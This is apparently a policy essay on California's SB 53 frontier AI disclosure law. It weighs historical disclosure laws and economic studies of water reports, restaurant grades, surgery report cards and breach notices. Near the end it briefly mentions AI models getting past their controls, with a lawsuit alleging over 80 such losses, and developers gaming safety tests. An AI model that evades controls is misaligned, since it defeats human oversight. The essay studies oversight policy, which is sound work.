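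Disclosure has been the basis of federal securities law for more than 90 years. Both the end-state view and the entrenchment view predict this outcome, though they disagree about whether disclosure was good enough. But the 1933 Act demands much more than SB 53 does. Independent accountants must certify a company's financial statements, investors can sue over false ones, and the federal regulator can halt an offering whose documents are misleading. Congress added stricter audits in 2002, after the Enron scandal. Federal securities disclosure became more reliable over time, but officials never judged whether an investment was good.

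### Toxic releases

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Congress responded in 1986 with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. The law requires larger manufacturers to report each year how much of each listed chemical they release into the air, water and land. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory, which sets no limit on the releases.

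This law is the most like SB 53 of the five, because companies publish facts about their own conduct and no official decides what is acceptable. But factories all report the same kind of number in the same format, which developers under SB 53 do not, so a newspaper could rank the worst polluters in its state within a day.

Stricter laws followed quickly. In July 1989, three years after the federal law, Massachusetts enacted the Toxics Use Reduction Act, which built on the federal list of chemicals. Companies that use large amounts of these chemicals must report how much they use, as well as how much they release, and must write a plan for using less, though they don't have to carry it out. They also pay fees that fund technical help for companies and a university institute that trains people to write the plans, in a deliberate attempt to build expertise.

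In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act and told the EPA to set emission standards for 189 toxic air pollutants. Supporters cited the Toxics Release Inventory, which showed that factories had released more than 2 billion pounds of toxic chemicals into the air in 1987. Of the five cases, this is the clearest example of disclosure helping to produce binding rules, though the bill had other causes and Congress had debated the subject for years.

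The 1990 law also avoided a scientific obstacle like the one in AI. Before then, the EPA had to decide what level of each pollutant was safe, and in 20 years it had set standards for only seven pollutants. Congress told the EPA to base the new limits on what the best-controlled factories already achieved. A legislature could likewise base requirements for AI safeguards on the best current practice, without first settling how much risk is acceptable. But it would need comparable results from every developer, which SB 53 doesn't require. It would also have to trust that the best current practice was good enough, and for a catastrophic risk it might not be.

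The 1986 law left states free to go further, and several did.

### Data breaches

In April 2002 hackers broke into a California payroll database that held the details of about 265,000 state employees, who didn't learn of the breach for weeks. Later that year California passed the first state law requiring organisations to notify people when someone has stolen their unencrypted personal data.

The notices soon had effects outside California. In early 2005 ChoicePoint, a company that sold personal records, told about 35,000 Californians that criminals had obtained their data. Officials in other states asked about their own residents, and the company then notified about 110,000 more people. After California's required notices exposed the breach, many states passed notification laws over the next two years, and by 2018 all 50 had one.

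However, states mostly adopted the same disclosure rule, and duties to protect the data came more slowly. California passed a law requiring "reasonable" security in 2004, and in 2018 it let people sue over some breaches that followed a failure to meet that standard. Massachusetts went furthest among the early states, with rules from 2010 that require a written security programme and encryption on laptops. About half the states now have some general security duty for businesses. Congress has never passed a general breach law, despite many bills, so it hasn't overridden the states' laws.

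These security duties are standards in the sense used earlier, not mandates. A company may collect personal data without showing anyone that it can keep the data secure, and the state usually learns about weak security from a breach. That is tolerable when the harm is a stolen card number, which the bank can cancel.

### The five cases compared

| Case | What companies had to disclose | What came next | What set it off | Did the disclosures or the agency matter? | Did federal law override the states? | View it supports |
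|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Truthful labels and some ingredients (1906) | Safety review in 1938 (32 years); proof of effectiveness in 1962 (56 years) | Poisonings in 1937; thalidomide | The agency did, the labels hardly | No | Transition, but only after disasters |
| Cigarettes | One fixed warning (1965) | FDA regulation in 2009 (44 years) | Decades of lawsuits and health campaigns | The label didn't; the FTC sought more and Congress blocked it | Yes, on packs and advertising | Entrenchment |
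| Securities | Facts about the company and the offering (1933) | Less state merit review in 1996 (63 years) | Complaints about cost and duplication | The federal system made state review look redundant | Not until 1996, then for most large offerings | End-state or entrenchment |
| Toxic releases | Yearly quantities released (1986) | State planning laws from 1989 (3 years); federal air standards in 1990 (4 years) | Published totals and older campaigns | Yes, the figures did | No | Transition, as far as standards |
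| Data breaches | Notice to the people affected (2002) | A security duty in California in 2004 (2 years), later in about half the states | Publicised breaches | Yes, the notices did | No | Transition, as far as a general duty of care |

Disclosure seems to have helped most where the information was specific and hard to dispute, such as pounds of a chemical or a letter about stolen records. In those two cases it led quickly to standards, but not to a requirement that companies get approval before acting. Drug companies did become subject to such a requirement, but labels contributed much less to it than patient deaths and an agency that had a bill ready.

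The cases also fit the idea that federal preemption does more than disclosure to entrench a weak rule. States added duties where federal law let them, but Congress barred them from adding cigarette warnings. This difference may partly reflect the industries' power, since a lobby strong enough to win preemption might have defeated stricter state rules anyway.

### The California Report's historical lessons

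Bommasani and colleagues, whose report shaped SB 53, drew lessons from the internet, consumer products and energy. They warned that AI companies' motives may differ from those of tobacco or oil companies, and that no two situations are entirely parallel.

They argue from the internet's history that early design choices are hard to undo. Engineers built the first networks for a small group of people who trusted one another, although researchers were already warning about security in the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant to count the machines online, but it spread out of his control and reached between 5 and 10 percent of them in a day. Governments dealt with such incidents one by one, and the underlying design remained insecure.

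Their general point is sound, but one of their figures is not. They say that the missed chance to secure the internet costs the United States "millions of dollars annually", and in the next sentence they put consumers' losses at 0.9 to 4.1 percent of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions of dollars. The missed chance was also less final than they suggest, because engineers later added encryption to most web traffic. Their argument supports acting early, but it doesn't settle whether the early action should be disclosure. If the chance to set rules soon passes, a legislature that uses it to pass a reporting law may not get another one for a mandate.

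Bommasani and colleagues conclude from the tobacco case that transparency is necessary but insufficient, and that outsiders must check what companies claim. They are right about the need for transparency from the companies, which privately confirmed that smoking was harmful while publicly casting doubt on it. But independent studies had linked smoking to cancer by the 1950s, and the Surgeon General had accepted the link before Congress required a weak warning label in 1965, so lawmakers had enough evidence to do more. Bommasani and colleagues mention that weaker federal rules preempted state efforts, but their guiding principles would have been stronger if they had warned about this.

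They also argue that openness protects companies from lawsuits. Tobacco companies paid an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion in the 25 years after a 1998 settlement with the states, partly because the lawsuits had exposed their deceptions. But California's suit against OpenAI relies heavily on the company's own statements, which suggests that openness can increase a company's legal risk, at least in the short run.

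Their energy example is the oil industry, which publicly doubted what its own research showed. Besides ExxonMobil's forecasts, they cite a 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute, a trade group, that warned of melting ice caps and rising seas. Bommasani and colleagues think that independent assessment could have led to better policy. But they also say that the companies' findings agreed with academic projections, so governments already had independent evidence. In 2006 the Stern Review, which the British government had commissioned, estimated that unchecked climate change would cost at least 5 percent of GDP a year, against about 1 percent for cutting emissions. Governments still didn't act quickly. Verification can help a government find out whether a company is telling the truth, but it may not persuade the government to act on the findings if doing so is expensive.

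The report's three short success stories are about safety rules, not disclosure laws. Regulators evaluate pesticides for safety, building codes set the height of a stair, and federal rules have required seat belts in new cars since 1968. Bommasani and colleagues use these examples to argue that regulation and innovation can coexist. In each, the government decides what is safe enough, a decision SB 53 leaves to developers.

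### How far the comparison goes

Five cases are too few to estimate how often disclosure laws lead to safety requirements, and choosing a different five could change the result. The federal pesticide law began in 1910 as a truthful labelling law and by 1972 required a safety review. The FDA required food labels to list trans fats starting in 2006 and decided in 2015 to remove their main source from the food supply. Adding these two cases would support the transition view. Adding calorie counts and most other facts on food labels, which have remained disclosures, would support the end-state view. Historians also tend to write about laws that led to further regulation, so disclosure laws that changed nothing are probably missing from any such list.

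Disasters make it harder to tell whether a disclosure law led to a stricter one. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), an article about the 1938 drug law, says scholars commonly observe that new regulatory statutes follow crises or scandals. If a crisis led to the stricter law, the earlier disclosure law may have played no part.

Comparing two laws partly separates the effect of disclosure laws from the effect of disasters. In 1901 contaminated smallpox vaccines and diphtheria antitoxins led to tetanus outbreaks that killed several children. No federal labelling law existed, yet in 1902 Congress required approval before sale for vaccines and other biological drugs, according to *History of Federal Regulation*, a page on a website critical of the FDA. When the elixir killed people in 1937, a labelling law had been in force for 31 years, and within a year Congress again required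 approval before sale. Congress reached the same kind of rule at about the same speed with and without an earlier labelling law. This is only one comparison, and the vaccine makers were a small industry that was easier to license.

The elixir also killed more than twice as many people as the 50 in SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk. A safety mandate that depends on such a disaster comes too late for the victims, and waiting for one assumes that the harm will stop once officials notice it. FDA inspectors recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons that the company had made, but nobody could recover a model whose weights are public or stolen.

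AI also changes much faster than these industries did. Bommasani and colleagues note that nearly a decade passed between Volvo's introduction of the modern seat belt in 1959 and the federal requirement, and that society has only a fraction of that time to settle the rules for AI. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every 16 months, the figure the Reason Foundation gave, it would double 24 times in the 32 years that drugs took, a gain of about 17 million-fold. Nobody knows whether that rate will continue for even a few years, but the drug timetable is still too slow for planning AI policy.

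Politics has sped up as well. The drug bill had been waiting for four years when the disaster came, while Governor Newsom reopened SB 53 less than nine months after it took effect. But a faster process gives officials less time to learn the work. When Kelsey received the thalidomide application in 1960, the FDA had been reviewing drugs for safety for 22 years.

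## Measured effects of mandatory disclosure

The end-state view holds only if disclosure makes companies behave more safely without a further rule. Nobody has measured this for frontier AI, but economists have measured it for water suppliers, restaurants, surgeons and companies that lose personal data. Most of their studies compare how a group covered by a disclosure law changed over time with how a similar group not covered by the law changed. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the law.

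### Fewer violations at water suppliers

Since 1998, American water suppliers have had to produce a yearly report for their customers that lists any violations of federal drinking water limits. Suppliers with up to 500 customers only have to provide it on request. Larger ones must publish it, for example in a local newspaper, and those with at least 10,000 customers must mail it. *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2022) used these cut-offs to measure the effect, following 46,900 suppliers from 1990 to 2001 and matching each one above a cut-off with a similar one below it.

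Suppliers that would have to publish averaged 0.127 health violations a year before the rule. Under the rule, their average fell by 0.023 while that of matched smaller suppliers rose by 0.016, a difference of 0.039, or about 31 percent of the starting level. After adjusting for size and state trends, Baker and colleagues estimated a reduction of around 33 percent, which lasted for at least the four years they could observe. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, had found reductions of 30 to 44 percent in total violations among larger Massachusetts suppliers that had to mail their reports.

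Households can't switch to another water supplier, so lost sales are unlikely to explain the effect. Political pressure could explain it, but the effect was no stronger in richer areas or in areas that voted differently. Baker and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that reporting led managers to improve how they ran their systems, though they had no data on operations to test this. If they are right, a disclosure duty can improve conduct even where customers have no power, which is the most encouraging result here for the end-state view.

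The data are incomplete. Federal auditors estimated that states correctly reported only 76 percent of health violations to the national database. An earlier study of Massachusetts also found suppliers sampling their water in ways that avoided detecting violations. Baker and colleagues couldn't check for this nationally, so part of the reduction may come from suppliers avoiding detection.

A larger problem with the comparison to SB 53 is that the water reports listed violations of existing federal limits, which suppliers were legally required to meet even before 1998. The study therefore measures the effect of adding disclosure to a binding standard, whereas California uses disclosure in place of one.

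### Cleaner restaurants and a disputed fall in illness

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station used hidden cameras to show filthy restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display a letter grade in the window. Inspectors had been scoring restaurants for years, so only the public grade was new.

Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, studied 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Average scores rose from about 75 to 90 out of 100, but roughly 10 points of that increase came from changes in how inspectors scored. Jin and Leslie attribute 4.4 points, or 5.3 percent, to mandatory grades. This estimate rests mainly on the change over time, because the county began grading every restaurant at its next inspection, leaving no ungraded group for comparison. Inspectors might also have become more generous once a low grade could hurt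 a business.

Sales records show that the grades gave owners a financial reason to care about hygiene. Before the grades, a restaurant's revenue didn't change with its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A raised revenue by 5.7 percent and a C lowered it by about 1 percent. For an average restaurant, with sales of $260,000 a year, the difference between an A and a C was about $17,000 a year.

Jin and Leslie's most influential finding was that restaurant hygiene grades cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20 percent compared with the rest of California. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, collected more years of data and found another cause for the drop. Before the grades were introduced, southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, which seems to have come mainly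 from contaminated eggs at a single ranch, and cases were already falling. In 1998 reported salmonella fell by about 20 percent in Los Angeles and by 41 percent in neighbouring Orange County, which didn't grade restaurants. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the other southern counties, as if those had introduced grades, they estimated an equally large effect.

In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that Los Angeles had improved relative to central and northern California, but conceded that the difference from the rest of southern California was not statistically significant. They suggested that the grades might also have improved restaurants in nearby counties. That could explain some of the drop in 1998, but not why cases began falling before then or why they fell faster in Orange County. Ho and colleagues have the better argument on illness, but they did not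 re-examine the scores or the revenue, so those results stand.

Newer evidence is suggestive at best. Food Safety Magazine describes an analysis of American outbreaks from 2016 to 2018 that found fewer reported outbreaks in places that posted grades at restaurants. Places that choose to post grades may also have better inspectors, which could explain the difference.

### Surgeons who chose healthier patients

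New York began publishing hospitals' death rates after coronary bypass surgery in December 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, so that hospitals wouldn't look bad for taking difficult cases.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, compared elderly patients in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states from 1987 to 1994, using records of nearly 1.8 million heart attacks. They measured illness by how much hospital care a patient had needed in the previous year. Bypass patients in the two states became 3.7 to 5.3 percent healthier by this measure relative to those elsewhere, but heart attack patients as a whole did not. Surgeons can choose whom to operate on, whereas hospitals have no control over who has a heart attack. Because doctors know more about a patient than the official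 adjustment captures, a surgeon can improve a published rate by turning away patients who are sicker than their records show.

The sickest patients did worse as a result. Among heart attack patients who had been in hospital the year before, the share readmitted with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4 percent. The report cards also brought some gains, as more of the severely ill went to teaching hospitals and healthier patients had slightly less heart failure. But costs rose for both groups, and Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

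Among bypass patients alone, the chance of dying within a year fell by about one percentage point, which Dranove and colleagues attribute to surgeons choosing healthier patients. Earlier studies had found a similar fall and reached the opposite conclusion, crediting the report cards with better care.

Their data cover at most four years of the programme, which is too short for weak surgeons to leave the field or for hospitals to improve gradually. They accept that the long-run benefits could be large.

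### Breach notices and identity theft

Data breach notices work partly because the people who receive them can watch their accounts or freeze their credit. In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (2011), Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti used Federal Trade Commission data to compare identity theft across states. According to the Kansas City Fed's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016), they estimated that adopting a disclosure law reduced identity theft by an average of 6.1 percent between 2002 and 2009.

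That effect is larger than it looks, because at most 35 percent of identity thefts with a known cause came from corporate breaches. If the laws reduced only those thefts, they prevented at least 17 percent of them. The Commission's figures may also understate the benefit, because they depend on victims' complaints and people who receive a notice may be more likely to complain.

*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the question of whether the laws are effective "far from settled", and Kesari (2024) describes scholars as pessimistic.

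### The general dispute about disclosure

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, the leading defenders of mandated disclosure, favour "targeted transparency", which means simple information that reaches people when they are making a decision. Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, the best-known critics, have called mandated disclosure a "spectacular failure".

Defenders and critics of mandatory disclosure both relied on the Los Angeles restaurant grades, as Ho and colleagues point out. Fung, Graham and Weil treated the grades as the model for other disclosure laws. Ben-Shahar and Schneider treated them as a welcome exception, according to *Fudging the Nudge*, though they later questioned the 20 percent fall in illness. Losing that finding hurts the defenders more, because it was their best evidence that disclosure improves health.

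In the water study, disclosure reduced violations, contrary to what the critics would expect. But most customers had no choice to make, so the defenders' account of why disclosure works doesn't explain the reduction either.

Defenders of disclosure have stronger evidence that presentation matters. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a San Francisco study conducted with the review site Yelp, found that showing official hygiene scores on the site reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 percent relative to higher-scoring ones. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants cut those intentions by a further 9 percent, and restaurants that received a warning became less likely to receive another. SB 53 does not provide for scores or warnings.

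### Frontier AI against the conditions for success

In these studies, disclosure worked best when it used a measure people could compare, when someone could act on the information, when there were enough events to show a pattern, and when companies had few ways to improve the measure without improving their conduct.

| Disclosure | Comparable measure | Who could act on it | Events to learn from | Ways to game it |
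|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking water reports | Violations of federal limits | Managers and local officials | Health violations in 6.9 percent of supplier-years | Sampling that misses violations |
| Restaurant grades | Official inspection score | Diners | About two inspections a year | Pressure on inspectors to be lenient |
| Surgery report cards | Death rate adjusted for illness | Patients and their doctors | Every bypass operation | Turning away very ill patients |
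| Breach notices | None | People whose data thieves took | Every breach that companies notify | Failing to notify |
| Frontier AI disclosures under SB 53 | None | Customers, investors and officials, but few of the people at risk | Few, because most reportable incidents require harm | Easier tests and vaguer promises |

A common measure would be easier to build for AI than for restaurants in one respect, because there are so few large developers. If an outside body ran the same tests on every model, a journalist could print the results in a short table. But the small number of companies also makes it nearly impossible to measure whether the law works. Jin and Leslie studied thousands of restaurants, and Baker and colleagues compared suppliers on both sides of a cut-off. SB 53 covers almost all the American companies that matter, and they release the same models everywhere, so researchers have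 no similar group without the duty to compare them with.

Most people at risk from AI are not the developers' customers. A diner who avoids a restaurant with a C hygiene grade protects herself from food poisoning, and the restaurant loses a sale. A bank that buys a coding assistant gets no safer from a pandemic by switching to a developer with better biological safeguards, because someone could still misuse the first developer's model. Even in restaurants, the link between hygiene and sales weakens when customers don't come back. Choices, an agricultural economics magazine, reports that hygiene tended to be worse in places with many tourists.

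Supporters of the end-state view could instead point to the water suppliers, whose managers seem to have improved without any threat to their sales. Having to write down how they assess catastrophic risk might likewise make developers more careful. But the largest developers were already doing much of this before the law, so the duty may add little. Unlike the water managers, they also have no legal limit to aim for.

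Disasters are too rare to show whether a law prevents them. Suppose a law halves the chance of an AI catastrophe from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent. The chance of a decade without one rises from about 90 to 95 percent, so ten years without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence that the law had worked. Foodborne illness poses a milder version of this problem. In a working paper, Ho and colleagues note that a few outbreaks cause most hospital admissions, so sound methods can't detect even substantial effects of restaurant grading.

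Near misses happen more often than actual harm. Water suppliers report every breach of a limit, even if nobody falls ill, and an AI law could similarly require developers to report how often their models get past controls. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges more than 80 losses of control, which suggests that one company alone might have enough events to show a trend. But a developer that monitored its models more closely would find more such failures and look worse than a careless competitor. Water regulators limit this problem by telling suppliers when to test and treating a missed test as a violation. An AI law would need similar rules about monitoring.

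Surgery is the closest precedent for how AI developers might game disclosure. Officials there defined the measure, collected clinical data and adjusted for difficult cases, yet surgeons still improved their numbers in a way that harmed patients. AI developers control far more of the measurement than surgeons did. Corvane, the invented company whose safeguards failed in 2 of 50 attacks, might report 0 of 50 for its next model by hiring less skilled attackers.

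Even a large effect might not be enough. If disclosure cut the risk from frontier developers by a third, about as much as it reduced water violations, the chance of a release contributing to 100,000 deaths in the earlier example would fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 15,000. Anyone who accepts the original estimate would probably want more than disclosure, though disclosure could reasonably satisfy someone who thinks the risk was much smaller to begin with.

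### Whether these studies bear on later laws

These studies can't show whether a disclosure law makes a later safety mandate more likely, because they measure what companies did, not what legislatures did next. To measure that effect, a researcher would need many similar states, some with disclosure laws and some without, and would compare how many mandates each group later passed. Only three states have disclosure laws for frontier AI, which is too few for this comparison, and none has a mandate.

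Knowing how well disclosure works wouldn't be enough to predict whether legislators would go on to require proof of safety. If developers became visibly safer, legislators might see less need for such a requirement, or they might conclude that developers could easily meet it. If disclosure failed, legislators might turn to stricter rules, but only if they noticed the failure, which can be hard to detect. When death rates for bypass surgery were published, the rates improved while sicker heart patients did worse, and researchers needed national hospital records to discover this.

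After Jin and Leslie published their study of restaurant grades in 2003, nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted grading. Ho and colleagues found that officials or commentators cited the fall in illness from that study in 61 percent of the debates they could identify, and nobody re-examined the finding until their own study 16 years later. Legislators copied a disclosure rule because they believed it worked, as the entrenchment view would predict. But restaurants already had to pass inspections, and nobody knows whether any of those places would otherwise have chosen stricter hygiene rules.
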